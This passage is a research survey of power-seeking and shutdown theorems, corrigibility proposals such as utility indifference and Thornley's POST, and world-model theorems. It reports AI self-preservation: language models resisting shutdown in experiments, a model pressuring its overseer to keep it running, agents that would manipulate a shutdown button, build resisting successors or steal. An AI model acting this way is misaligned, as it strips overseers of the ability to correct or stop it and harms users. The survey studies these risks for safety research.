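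This confirmed a conjecture of Turner and colleagues, whose own theorem showed only that at least as many permutations favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Under the stronger result, if going right leads to 500 times as many similar options as going left, then at least 500 times as many permutations favour right as favour left.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the proof covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options, even if it doesn't choose the best outcome. For example, an agent that *minimizes* utility dies only if death has the lowest utility, which is true of two of the six assignments. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive under two assignments and equally likely to die or survive under the other four. "Most" here means that more assignments favour survival than death, even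 if those favouring survival aren't a majority.

Learning agents can qualify as well. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A bandit learner tries moves, estimates the reward of each, and keeps choosing the one with the highest estimate. It may never try the best move, so it isn't optimal. Even so, at least four times as many reward settings lead it to prefer one of the other four moves as lead it to prefer going down.

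### When a random chooser seeks power

A procedure that ignores its setting and picks each of Pac-Man's three outcomes with probability 1/3 also meets the definition. It survives two thirds of the time under every setting, so no setting favours death and there is nothing to retarget. A procedure that always picks the apple is likewise retargetable from death to survival, even though no setting changes its choice. A procedure that always picks death isn't retargetable, because no setting makes it favour survival.

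So the theorem now also covers agents that have no reason to seek power. A maximizer that survives to get the apple would usually give something up or take some risk to stay alive. The random chooser survives only because two of its three options involve surviving, and it would give up nothing to do so. Turner and Tadepalli recover the same conclusion for both, that a procedure tends to pick from the larger set of outcomes.

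The outcome also depends on what the procedure chooses between. Suppose going down the ladder is the only first move in *Montezuma's Revenge* that doesn't kill the player. A procedure that ranks the five moves usually picks one of the four deadly ones. A procedure that ranks the places where the player could end up usually goes down the ladder, because the player can end up in far more places by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over moves less worrying but less useful in practice.

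The random chooser for the whole game picks what the screen should show after 1,000 steps, then plays the moves that lead to it. The paper compares this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Most possible screens show places outside the first room, so this chooser usually leaves it.

DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. Changing the rewards could affect whether an algorithm that can explore three more rooms leaves. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword.

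The random chooser therefore qualifies and DQN doesn't, because the model lets the random chooser reach any outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent chooses optimally, but they do assume that it is capable enough to reach the larger set of outcomes, and that its choices either respond to its setting in the right way or already favour that set. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method that can train an agent for many tasks is more useful. They did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

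### From reward functions to learned goals

An agent trained on a reward function that makes avoiding shutdown optimal may not care about the reward. Turner raised this problem himself in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Rewards reinforce some behaviors by changing a network's parameters, which is different from giving the network the goal of getting rewards. Turner and Tadepalli repeat the warning in their paper and say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they treat it as a description of an agent's goals.

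A trained agent may not pursue reward, which is a serious problem for applying the theorem about optimal policies to it. The retargetability theorem may avoid this problem because it can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its setting. The agent then doesn't have to pursue reward, but changing the reward function must change the agent's behaviour in the way the proof requires. In what they call speculation, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that it would, because different rewards would probably produce different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

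Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent has learned a random goal from this set and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

Suppose a delivery robot's training rewards determine how it values every place it visited, and it then arrives somewhere with many unfamiliar rooms. Goals that differ only in how they value those rooms fit the training equally well. So we can permute the rooms' values without contradicting the robot's training, and the counting argument applies again.

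This makes the conclusion more relevant to trained systems, but requires two new assumptions: that the agent has a goal of this kind, and that training picks it at random from the compatible ones. Clark (2026) observes in *The Veto Variable* that this replaces the idealization of optimality with one about training. Training methods have biases, and a network that has learned from human writing is unlikely to value unfamiliar things at random. For example, if the robot has learned that people want it to stop when asked, this might carry over to the new situation. The theorem can't settle whether it will, because it assumes that every compatible goal is equally likely.

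### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow leaves out training and reinforcement learning and asks what decision theory implies about an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that leave it with more choices later. He doesn't find a bias toward self-preservation, and holds that we should give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival.

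The bias toward keeping the same desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. Convergence arguments need an answer because they rely on the claim that some things promote almost any goal.

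Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, recovers a more general form of the claim. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, with choices at some points and chance events at others, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, but its utility function doesn't have to be a sum of rewards over time. Tarsney assumes only three things about the probability distribution from which this function comes:

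- Every way of reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes is equally likely.
- No range of utility functions has probability zero.
- The agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

A position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about, and one position gives it more power than another if this set is larger. Tarsney makes "larger" precise in four ways, each with a different consequence for an agent choosing between two positions:

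| What the more powerful position offers | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely than not to choose it |
| Every such lottery, with room to improve on each in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| Every such lottery and more, after permuting the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Every such lottery with room to improve, after permuting the outcomes | More likely than not to choose it |

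In the first case, the more powerful position is at least as good for every utility function and strictly better for some. In the second, it is strictly better for every utility function that doesn't treat all outcomes alike, because the agent can take whatever lottery it would choose in the less powerful position and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

In the third case, having more lotteries may not make a position more attractive. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a matching lottery plus one more. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally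 likely, and the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

Gallow had objected that some definitions of power guarantee that power is useful, which makes instrumental convergence easy to prove but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent can have a utility of 0.5 for certain, or try for a more powerful position worth 0.6 at the risk of an outcome worth 0. It will try if the risk is below one in six. When there is room to improve in every direction, an agent with almost any utility function, unlike one that chooses at random, will accept a risk like this if it is small enough.

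The results also cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that no longer exists can't influence what happens, so its death leads to a single lottery. If we assume it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival offers every lottery that death does, and usually more. The results recover a bias toward survival only under this assumption. Free information also never removes a lottery, for much the same reason as in Good's theorem on the value of information.

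### Why power can't rank every option

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney's four relations may all fail to apply to them. He proves that no better definition can fix this completely. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can choose one of two powers. The power to exclude lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The power to promote lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

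An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 from the power to exclude an outcome and 5/6 from the power to promote one. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 from the power to exclude and 1/2 from the power to promote. Tarsney's assumptions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and others in which nearly all are hard to please. So any definition that ranks one of these powers above the other predicts the wrong choice under some permitted distribution. A similar example exists for any number of outcomes from three up.

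A definition of power that applies to every pair of positions can't also be used to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Without the assumptions of reinforcement learning, the result is more general but weaker, and it applies only where the options are comparable.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better in any other position, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the theory would predict more about a superhuman system with a good chance of taking complete control than about one among many powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

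Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power has to limit another's, but neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues prove when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

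### Dreamland

In 2024 Thorstad argued that the power-seeking theorems don't establish the claims that arguments about existential risk rely on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops his case further. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, and agents that do pursue it may not go so far as to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

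Thorstad's most original objection uses an example called Dreamland. He replaces the single "off" state in the two-room environment with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by the original theorem most reward functions favour entering it. With 100 states, Dreamland contains 50 copies of the two places to stay in the right-hand room. By Turner and Tadepalli's version, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward then prefers Dreamland under at least 50 times as many permutations as it prefers that room.

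If real agents would behave this way, developers could make them harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat counting one sheep much like counting another, the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter. But then we can't conclude much from a model representing shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

A defender could reply that we should count the differences that matter to agents instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this when they assign rewards to the items the player has collected rather than to each screen separately. If all the states of Dreamland have the same relevant features, they count as one, and the original result holds again. This reply seems right, but it requires judging which features an agent will care about. The money pump argument had the same difficulty once outcomes could be whole histories,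 and it needed a rule for which differences between histories count.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent from permutations of its values, because the agent maximizes the values it actually has. For example, he gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. The reverse assignment is in the same orbit, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to his options adds many permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to harm her.

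The permutations matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad doubts this for capable systems that have learned a great deal about human morality. As an example, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model has learned why this would be wrong, but only weak evidence about what it would do if it could gain power by acting otherwise.

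Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They agree that designers don't choose reward functions at random, but warn that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the theorems describe what designers have to prevent but don't address how likely they are to succeed. Tarsney similarly doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he thinks it is unclear whether developers will find it hard to remove the tendency to seek power. If it is hard, he adds, even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

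Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an informal version of the argument that doesn't count goals. Carlsmith expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to have an incentive to seek power, because power is useful for achieving those objectives. But he allows that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since developers would be trying to prevent power-seeking, whereas evolution often selected for it in humans.

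Clark's argument also avoids any distribution over goals. Suppose an agent would achieve its goal if left alone, but there is a 10 percent chance that people will stop it or change its goal first. If everything else stays the same, lowering that chance makes the agent more likely to achieve its original goal, whatever that goal is. This holds for each such agent individually, so Thorstad's objection to permutations doesn't apply.

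In exchange, Clark needs strong assumptions about the agent's goal. The agent must consider the goal settled and see no value in having people correct its mistakes, and the goal mustn't depend on the welfare of the people who hold the veto. An agent that is unsure what people want may prefer to keep the veto, as in the off-switch game. The result also gives only the direction of the incentive, so the agent has no reason to weaken the veto if every way of doing so would hurt its goal more than help it. Clark assumes complete preferences, so the argument doesn't cover the agents in Thornley's shutdown proposal, whose preferences are deliberately incomplete.

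## Shutdown theorems once preferences may be incomplete

Thornley proposed such agents as a solution to the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. They wanted more than an agent that stops when told. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent:

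- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes, including when it builds other agents.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down is always worth as much to the agent as carrying on. Suppose an agent expects 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. The correction adds 10 to the value of shutdown. If *p* is the probability that someone presses the button, the agent's expected utility is

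*p*(0 + 10) + (1 − *p*)10 = 10.

This doesn't depend on *p*, so the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press.

By the same calculation, the agent has no reason to repair a broken button or to make sure that the agents it builds have one, because it values every action by what it would achieve if nobody pressed the button. As Carey's example showed, it will even dismantle the button if it can use the parts.

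The agent can also gain by influencing *when* people press the button. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the correction matches the utility the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. The agent's expected utility is then 5. But if the agent arranges for someone to press the button exactly when the project fails, the project always succeeds when nobody presses it, and the agent's expected utility rises to 10.

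*Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, proposes a variant called causal indifference. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[*R*ᴺ | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*ˢ | do(*H* = 0)].

The first term is the agent's ordinary reward if we set the human's instruction to "carry on", whatever the agent has done to influence it. The second is a penalty for failing to shut down if we set the instruction to "stop". Because of the penalty, the agent keeps itself able to obey and doesn't build other agents that would resist. The guarantee holds only if obedience is possible, shutting down does no harm on average, and the human stays vigilant enough to give the order when it is needed.

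### Three theorems about a button

Soares and his co-authors proved that expected utility maximizers often have an incentive to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents.

In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens afterwards. The theorem has six premises:

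- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X* to a lower one, with *Y* as the alternative.

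An agent like this tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and tries to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. It does so because tampering leaves the two prospects unchanged but makes the one it prefers more likely. The theorem doesn't assume completeness, so it doesn't cover an agent that has no preference about whether the button is pressed.

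The Second Theorem shows that agents with complete preferences rarely lack a preference between two options. Suppose an agent has no preference between *X* and *Y*. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so the agent must be indifferent. By transitivity, any improvement or worsening of either option then creates a preference, just as adding a cent to one of two ten-dollar bills makes that option preferable.

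In Thornley's example, an agent has either a short or a long run before shutdown and discovers between 0 and 5 facts. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. The agent therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

The Third Theorem concerns agents that have to pay for tampering, for instance by spending time on it. It drops the premise about attempted tampering, but requires completeness, transitivity, independence from other options, and indifference between runs with the same results at every step and the same time of shutdown. It also requires patience. Suppose the agent would always give up 50 facts today to discover 101 more tomorrow. Compare a run in which it discovers 50 facts today and 200 tomorrow with one in which it discovers 50 today and someone then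 shuts it down. By completeness, one of two things is true:

1. The longer run is at least as good. The agent prefers 0 facts today and 301 tomorrow to the longer run, so it also prefers this to discovering 50 and shutting down. It would give up 50 facts to avoid shutdown.
2. The shorter run is better. The agent prefers the longer run to one with 100 facts today and 99 tomorrow, so it also prefers the shorter run to that. It would give up 50 facts to *be* shut down.

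More patient agents would pay more, and an agent without patience wouldn't be much use.

Thorstad objects that in the First Theorem nobody asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. As in the off-switch game, an order to stop is evidence of harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also care whether it disobeyed. Benavoli and colleagues include such requests in the assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each option.

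Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering. But penalizing an agent for blocking the button may teach it only not to block the button. It could still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against a press or build a decoy. Thorstad replies that we would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning. He is right that the theorems don't establish that it would be. But a warning only helps if the agent trusts the person giving it or cares what they want, and the robot with the sign error in Carey's example would have ignored it.

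### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a safeguard for agents that don't care what people want. The agent must satisfy POST, or "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. This safeguard requires neither uncertainty about human preferences, as the off-switch game does, nor a reward for deference, as Nayebi's design does.

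With POST, the fact-discovering agent has no preference in any of the 36 pairs. The drinker would prefer the cocoa to the gamble if the cocoa became cheap enough, but the fact-discovering agent would have no preference even between one fact in a short run and a million in a long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X*, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

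An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be safe. Thornley replies that an agent in the real world never chooses between trajectories whose lengths are certain, because shutdown might come early or late whatever the agent does. A competent agent gives every length some probability, since updating on evidence can't raise a probability of zero. It therefore always chooses between lotteries in which the same lengths are possible, and POST allows preferences between those.

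His argument that it will prefer to allow shutdown has three steps:

1. If the agent satisfies POST and three mild conditions, such as having no cyclic preferences, it has no preference between lotteries unless the same lengths are possible in both.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to change the odds among things it has no preference between. If a wheel is about to choose your ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
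3. So the agent never pays to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. It means that if *X* is at least as good as *Y* given each possible length, and better given some length, the agent chooses *X*.

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown would cost it one paperclip now:

| | If shutdown comes after one step | If it comes after two steps | Expected total |
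|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximizer resists shutdown, because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8 and allowing shutdown has 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time and allows shutdown, because that is better in both columns. It does this even though its goal has nothing to do with what people want.

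Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for a short run and the other for a long run. For these Thornley derives Neutrality+. He assumes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness, hold among lotteries of any single length *l*, which gives a utility function *u_l* for each length. The agent's indifference between certain mixed lotteries fixes how the units of these functions compare. With transitivity and a weak form of independence, it follows that the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

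Σ *u_l*(*X*) > Σ *u_l*(*Y*),

where *u_l*(*X*) is the expected utility of *X* given length *l*, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Here the probabilities are missing, so the agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die. If each paperclip counts equally, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

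Thornley therefore drops completeness only for choices between trajectories of different lengths, which the agent encounters in training. The agent's preferences are still complete over all the choices it will face in use.

The result also requires that resisting leave the agent worse off given each length. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, since resisting takes time and energy, but he describes an exception. Suppose the agent would take surviving an attempt to resist as a sign that it is powerful, and so would expect 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality then no longer determines whether the agent resists, and under the formula for Neutrality+ resisting comes out ahead, 10 to 4. Thornley answers that surviving after *allowing* shutdown would also be good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent continue. He adds that surviving a feeble attempt to resist would be even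 stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. These expectations about real agents are plausible, but he doesn't prove them.

### Training agents to satisfy POST

Standard training tends to produce complete preferences in Thornley's behavioural sense, because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never chooses at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore designed a reward function that favours random choice between lengths. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

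λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*,

where λ is between 0 and 1, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With two lengths and λ = 0.8, an agent that has chosen the short run four times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.64 if it does so again, and by about 1.56 if it switches. It can't remember when to switch, so its best policy is to randomize.

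This worked for simple agents in grid worlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them in unfamiliar grid worlds, each with a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. The new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, and ordinary agents scored 0. Usefulness was the share of available coins an agent collected given the length it chose. The new agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms, while ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. Ordinary agents did better in the training grid worlds, so the randomness may have reduced overfitting.

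An expanded June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both were trained on 2,048 written scenarios, each with a better and a worse option for each of two run lengths, short and long. After training, both models divided their choices almost evenly between the two better options in new kinds of task.

The more important test used 500 scenarios unlike those in training, in which a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. As in the paperclip example, this trade always raised its expected score. After training, Qwen's average probability of making the trade fell from 62 to 30 percent, and Llama's from 42 to 23 percent. Before training, the trade was each model's most likely choice in more than half of the scenarios. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice in under 1 percent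 of scenarios for Qwen and in none for Llama.

Training on POST moved the models towards Neutrality, as the theory predicts, although a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score given each trajectory length, so it seems to have learned partly to avoid affecting shutdown and not just to ignore it. In an earlier test, the rate at which a smaller model influenced a human overseer to keep itself running fell from 91 to 47 percent, which is still far too high for a safeguard.

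POST would be a poor backup if it were as hard to train reliably as good values are. Thornley expects it to be easier, because POST is a simple condition and trainers can directly observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

### Keeping the preferences incomplete

An agent might complete its preferences to protect itself from money pumps. Thornley answers that developers can train it to stick to a plan instead, even if Gustafsson is right that sticking to one is irrational.

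### Successors that resist

A neutral agent might build other agents that aren't neutral. A reply in the comments on the June 2026 post concedes that POST doesn't rule this out. The agent would build them if doing so helped enough given each possible trajectory length. Thornley expects the risk to be small because the easiest way for an AI system to make another agent is to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable agent with different preferences, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. It also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide the attempt merely to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing. These considerations make non-neutral successors less likely, but they don't satisfy the fourth requirement from 2015.

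### The cost in usefulness

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would still press the button half the time and average 51, although it could have had 100. It would get a perfect usefulness score in both cases, because the score compares its result only with the best result for the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but an agent that always pressed the button would have the kind of preference they are trying to remove.

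Thornley replies that deployed agents will follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing randomly between lengths. Suppose an agent manages a user's money and can earn $1 today or $3 tomorrow, with a small chance of shutdown in between. Earning $1 today scores 1 + 1 = 2 over the two possible lengths, and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. It also tries to avoid being hit by a car, because only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown.

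But it will be reckless about anything that might lead people to shut it down. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 for its user by working or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes shutdown 99 percent likely, and working makes it 1 percent likely. On average, the user gets $100 if the agent works and $3 if it steals. The agent steals, because stealing brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about theft. This is better than an agent that steals and can't be stopped, but developers would discover some of its faults only after it had done damage.

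Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown otherwise. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. But none of the tasks could have caused serious harm, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a model would do when stopping it mattered much more.

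## Theorems that capable agents must contain a model of the world

The theorems about power-seeking and shutdown concern what an agent will do given its preferences. According to another group of theorems, an agent that does well enough at enough different tasks must contain a model of its environment, whatever its preferences. If so, developers can't build general agents out of reflexes alone, but they might be able to extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans.

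### The good regulator theorem

The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in some state *s*, a regulator that responds with an action *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. For a thermostat, the system is the weather and the outcome is the temperature of the room. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

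−Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome gets harder to predict.

Suppose that in cold weather the thermostat sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, which leads to two different temperatures. The thermostat isn't optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always taking the action that leads to the temperature that is more common overall, or either action if the two are equally common. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only between actions that have the same outcome, and Conant and Ashby regard such randomizing as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator has one fixed action for each state of the system, which is why they call it a model of the system. They infer that an efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

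The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish the claim in its title, because the fixed action may be the same for every state. A roof keeps the floor dry in any weather without changing, so by this definition a roof is a model of the weather. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes the same objection. It also describes a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as a good regulator because the outcome is predictable. The regulator also sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer anything.

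*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that the state and the action fully determine the outcome. This adds cases to the theorem without removing any, so it still covers the roof.

### Not knowing which task will come

Wentworth, who had proposed the committees of subagents, published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* in 2021. In his version, the regulator has to store information before it receives the input that determines what the information is for.

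Suppose you look at the sky in the morning, write yourself a note, and make a decision in the evening using only the note. If the decision is whether to take an umbrella, and you take one whenever the chance of rain is above 40 percent, the note can be a single word. But suppose the decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and you won't know its price until the evening. At 30.5 cents, you should buy if the chance of rain is 31 percent and refuse if it is 30 percent. Since the price could be anything, the note has to contain the exact probability.

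In general, the regulator observes *X*, keeps a summary *M*, then learns from *Y* which task it faces, and acts. Wentworth assumes that it acts optimally and that *M* contains as little information as optimal action allows. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that if two observations justify different beliefs about the system, some task has a different best action under each. *M* is then equivalent to the Bayesian posterior for the system's state given *X*. It must distinguish observations that justify different beliefs, because the regulator needs to act differently after them on some task. Since *M* is minimal, it distinguishes no others, because the same plans are optimal whenever the beliefs are the same.

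This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the theorem requires an optimal agent with no room for superfluous memories. Later theorems need neither assumption. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose performance stays within some margin of the best possible under each of many different changes to its environment. They prove that an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from the agent's policies, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal.

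### Recovering a model from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens and colleagues wanted to settle an old dispute in AI about whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal representation of the world. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it does not, and that the world is its own best model.

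The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. A goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot's composite goal might be to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

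The agent doesn't have to be optimal, just as in Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem. For every composite goal up to some depth, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · (highest possible P(success)).

An agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

Now suppose we want to find out how likely a door is to open when a robot pushes it. The true probability is 0.7, and the robot is somewhere else in the building. We give it a composite goal with two branches:

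- make "push" its first action, then go to the door, push it ten times, and have it open at most *k* times;
- make "wait" its first action, then do the same and have the door open more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only choose the likelier branch, and its first action reveals the choice:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first action |
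|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | wait |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

An optimal robot switches from waiting to pushing at *k* = 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10 without having to watch it push the door. A robot with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse branch when the two chances are within a factor of two. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

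For a transition with probability *p* and a goal with *N* attempts, which has a depth of 2*N* + 1, the error is at most

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ)) ).

For the door and δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.2 with ten attempts and 0.02 with a thousand. Even if the robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, a thousand attempts bring the error below 0.05. So an agent that usually fails at very long goals may still have to contain an accurate model. For nearly optimal agents, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper estimate, with one term that shrinks like δ/√*N* and another like 1/*N*.

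The agent can still not know about rare events. If the door comes off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, a robot with δ = 0.5 and goals that span a thousand attempts may act as if this never happens.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model. If every action available in a state has the same effects, any choice is optimal for such an agent, whatever those effects are, so its choices carry no information about them. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that no procedure can recover even rough transition probabilities from an optimal agent of this kind.

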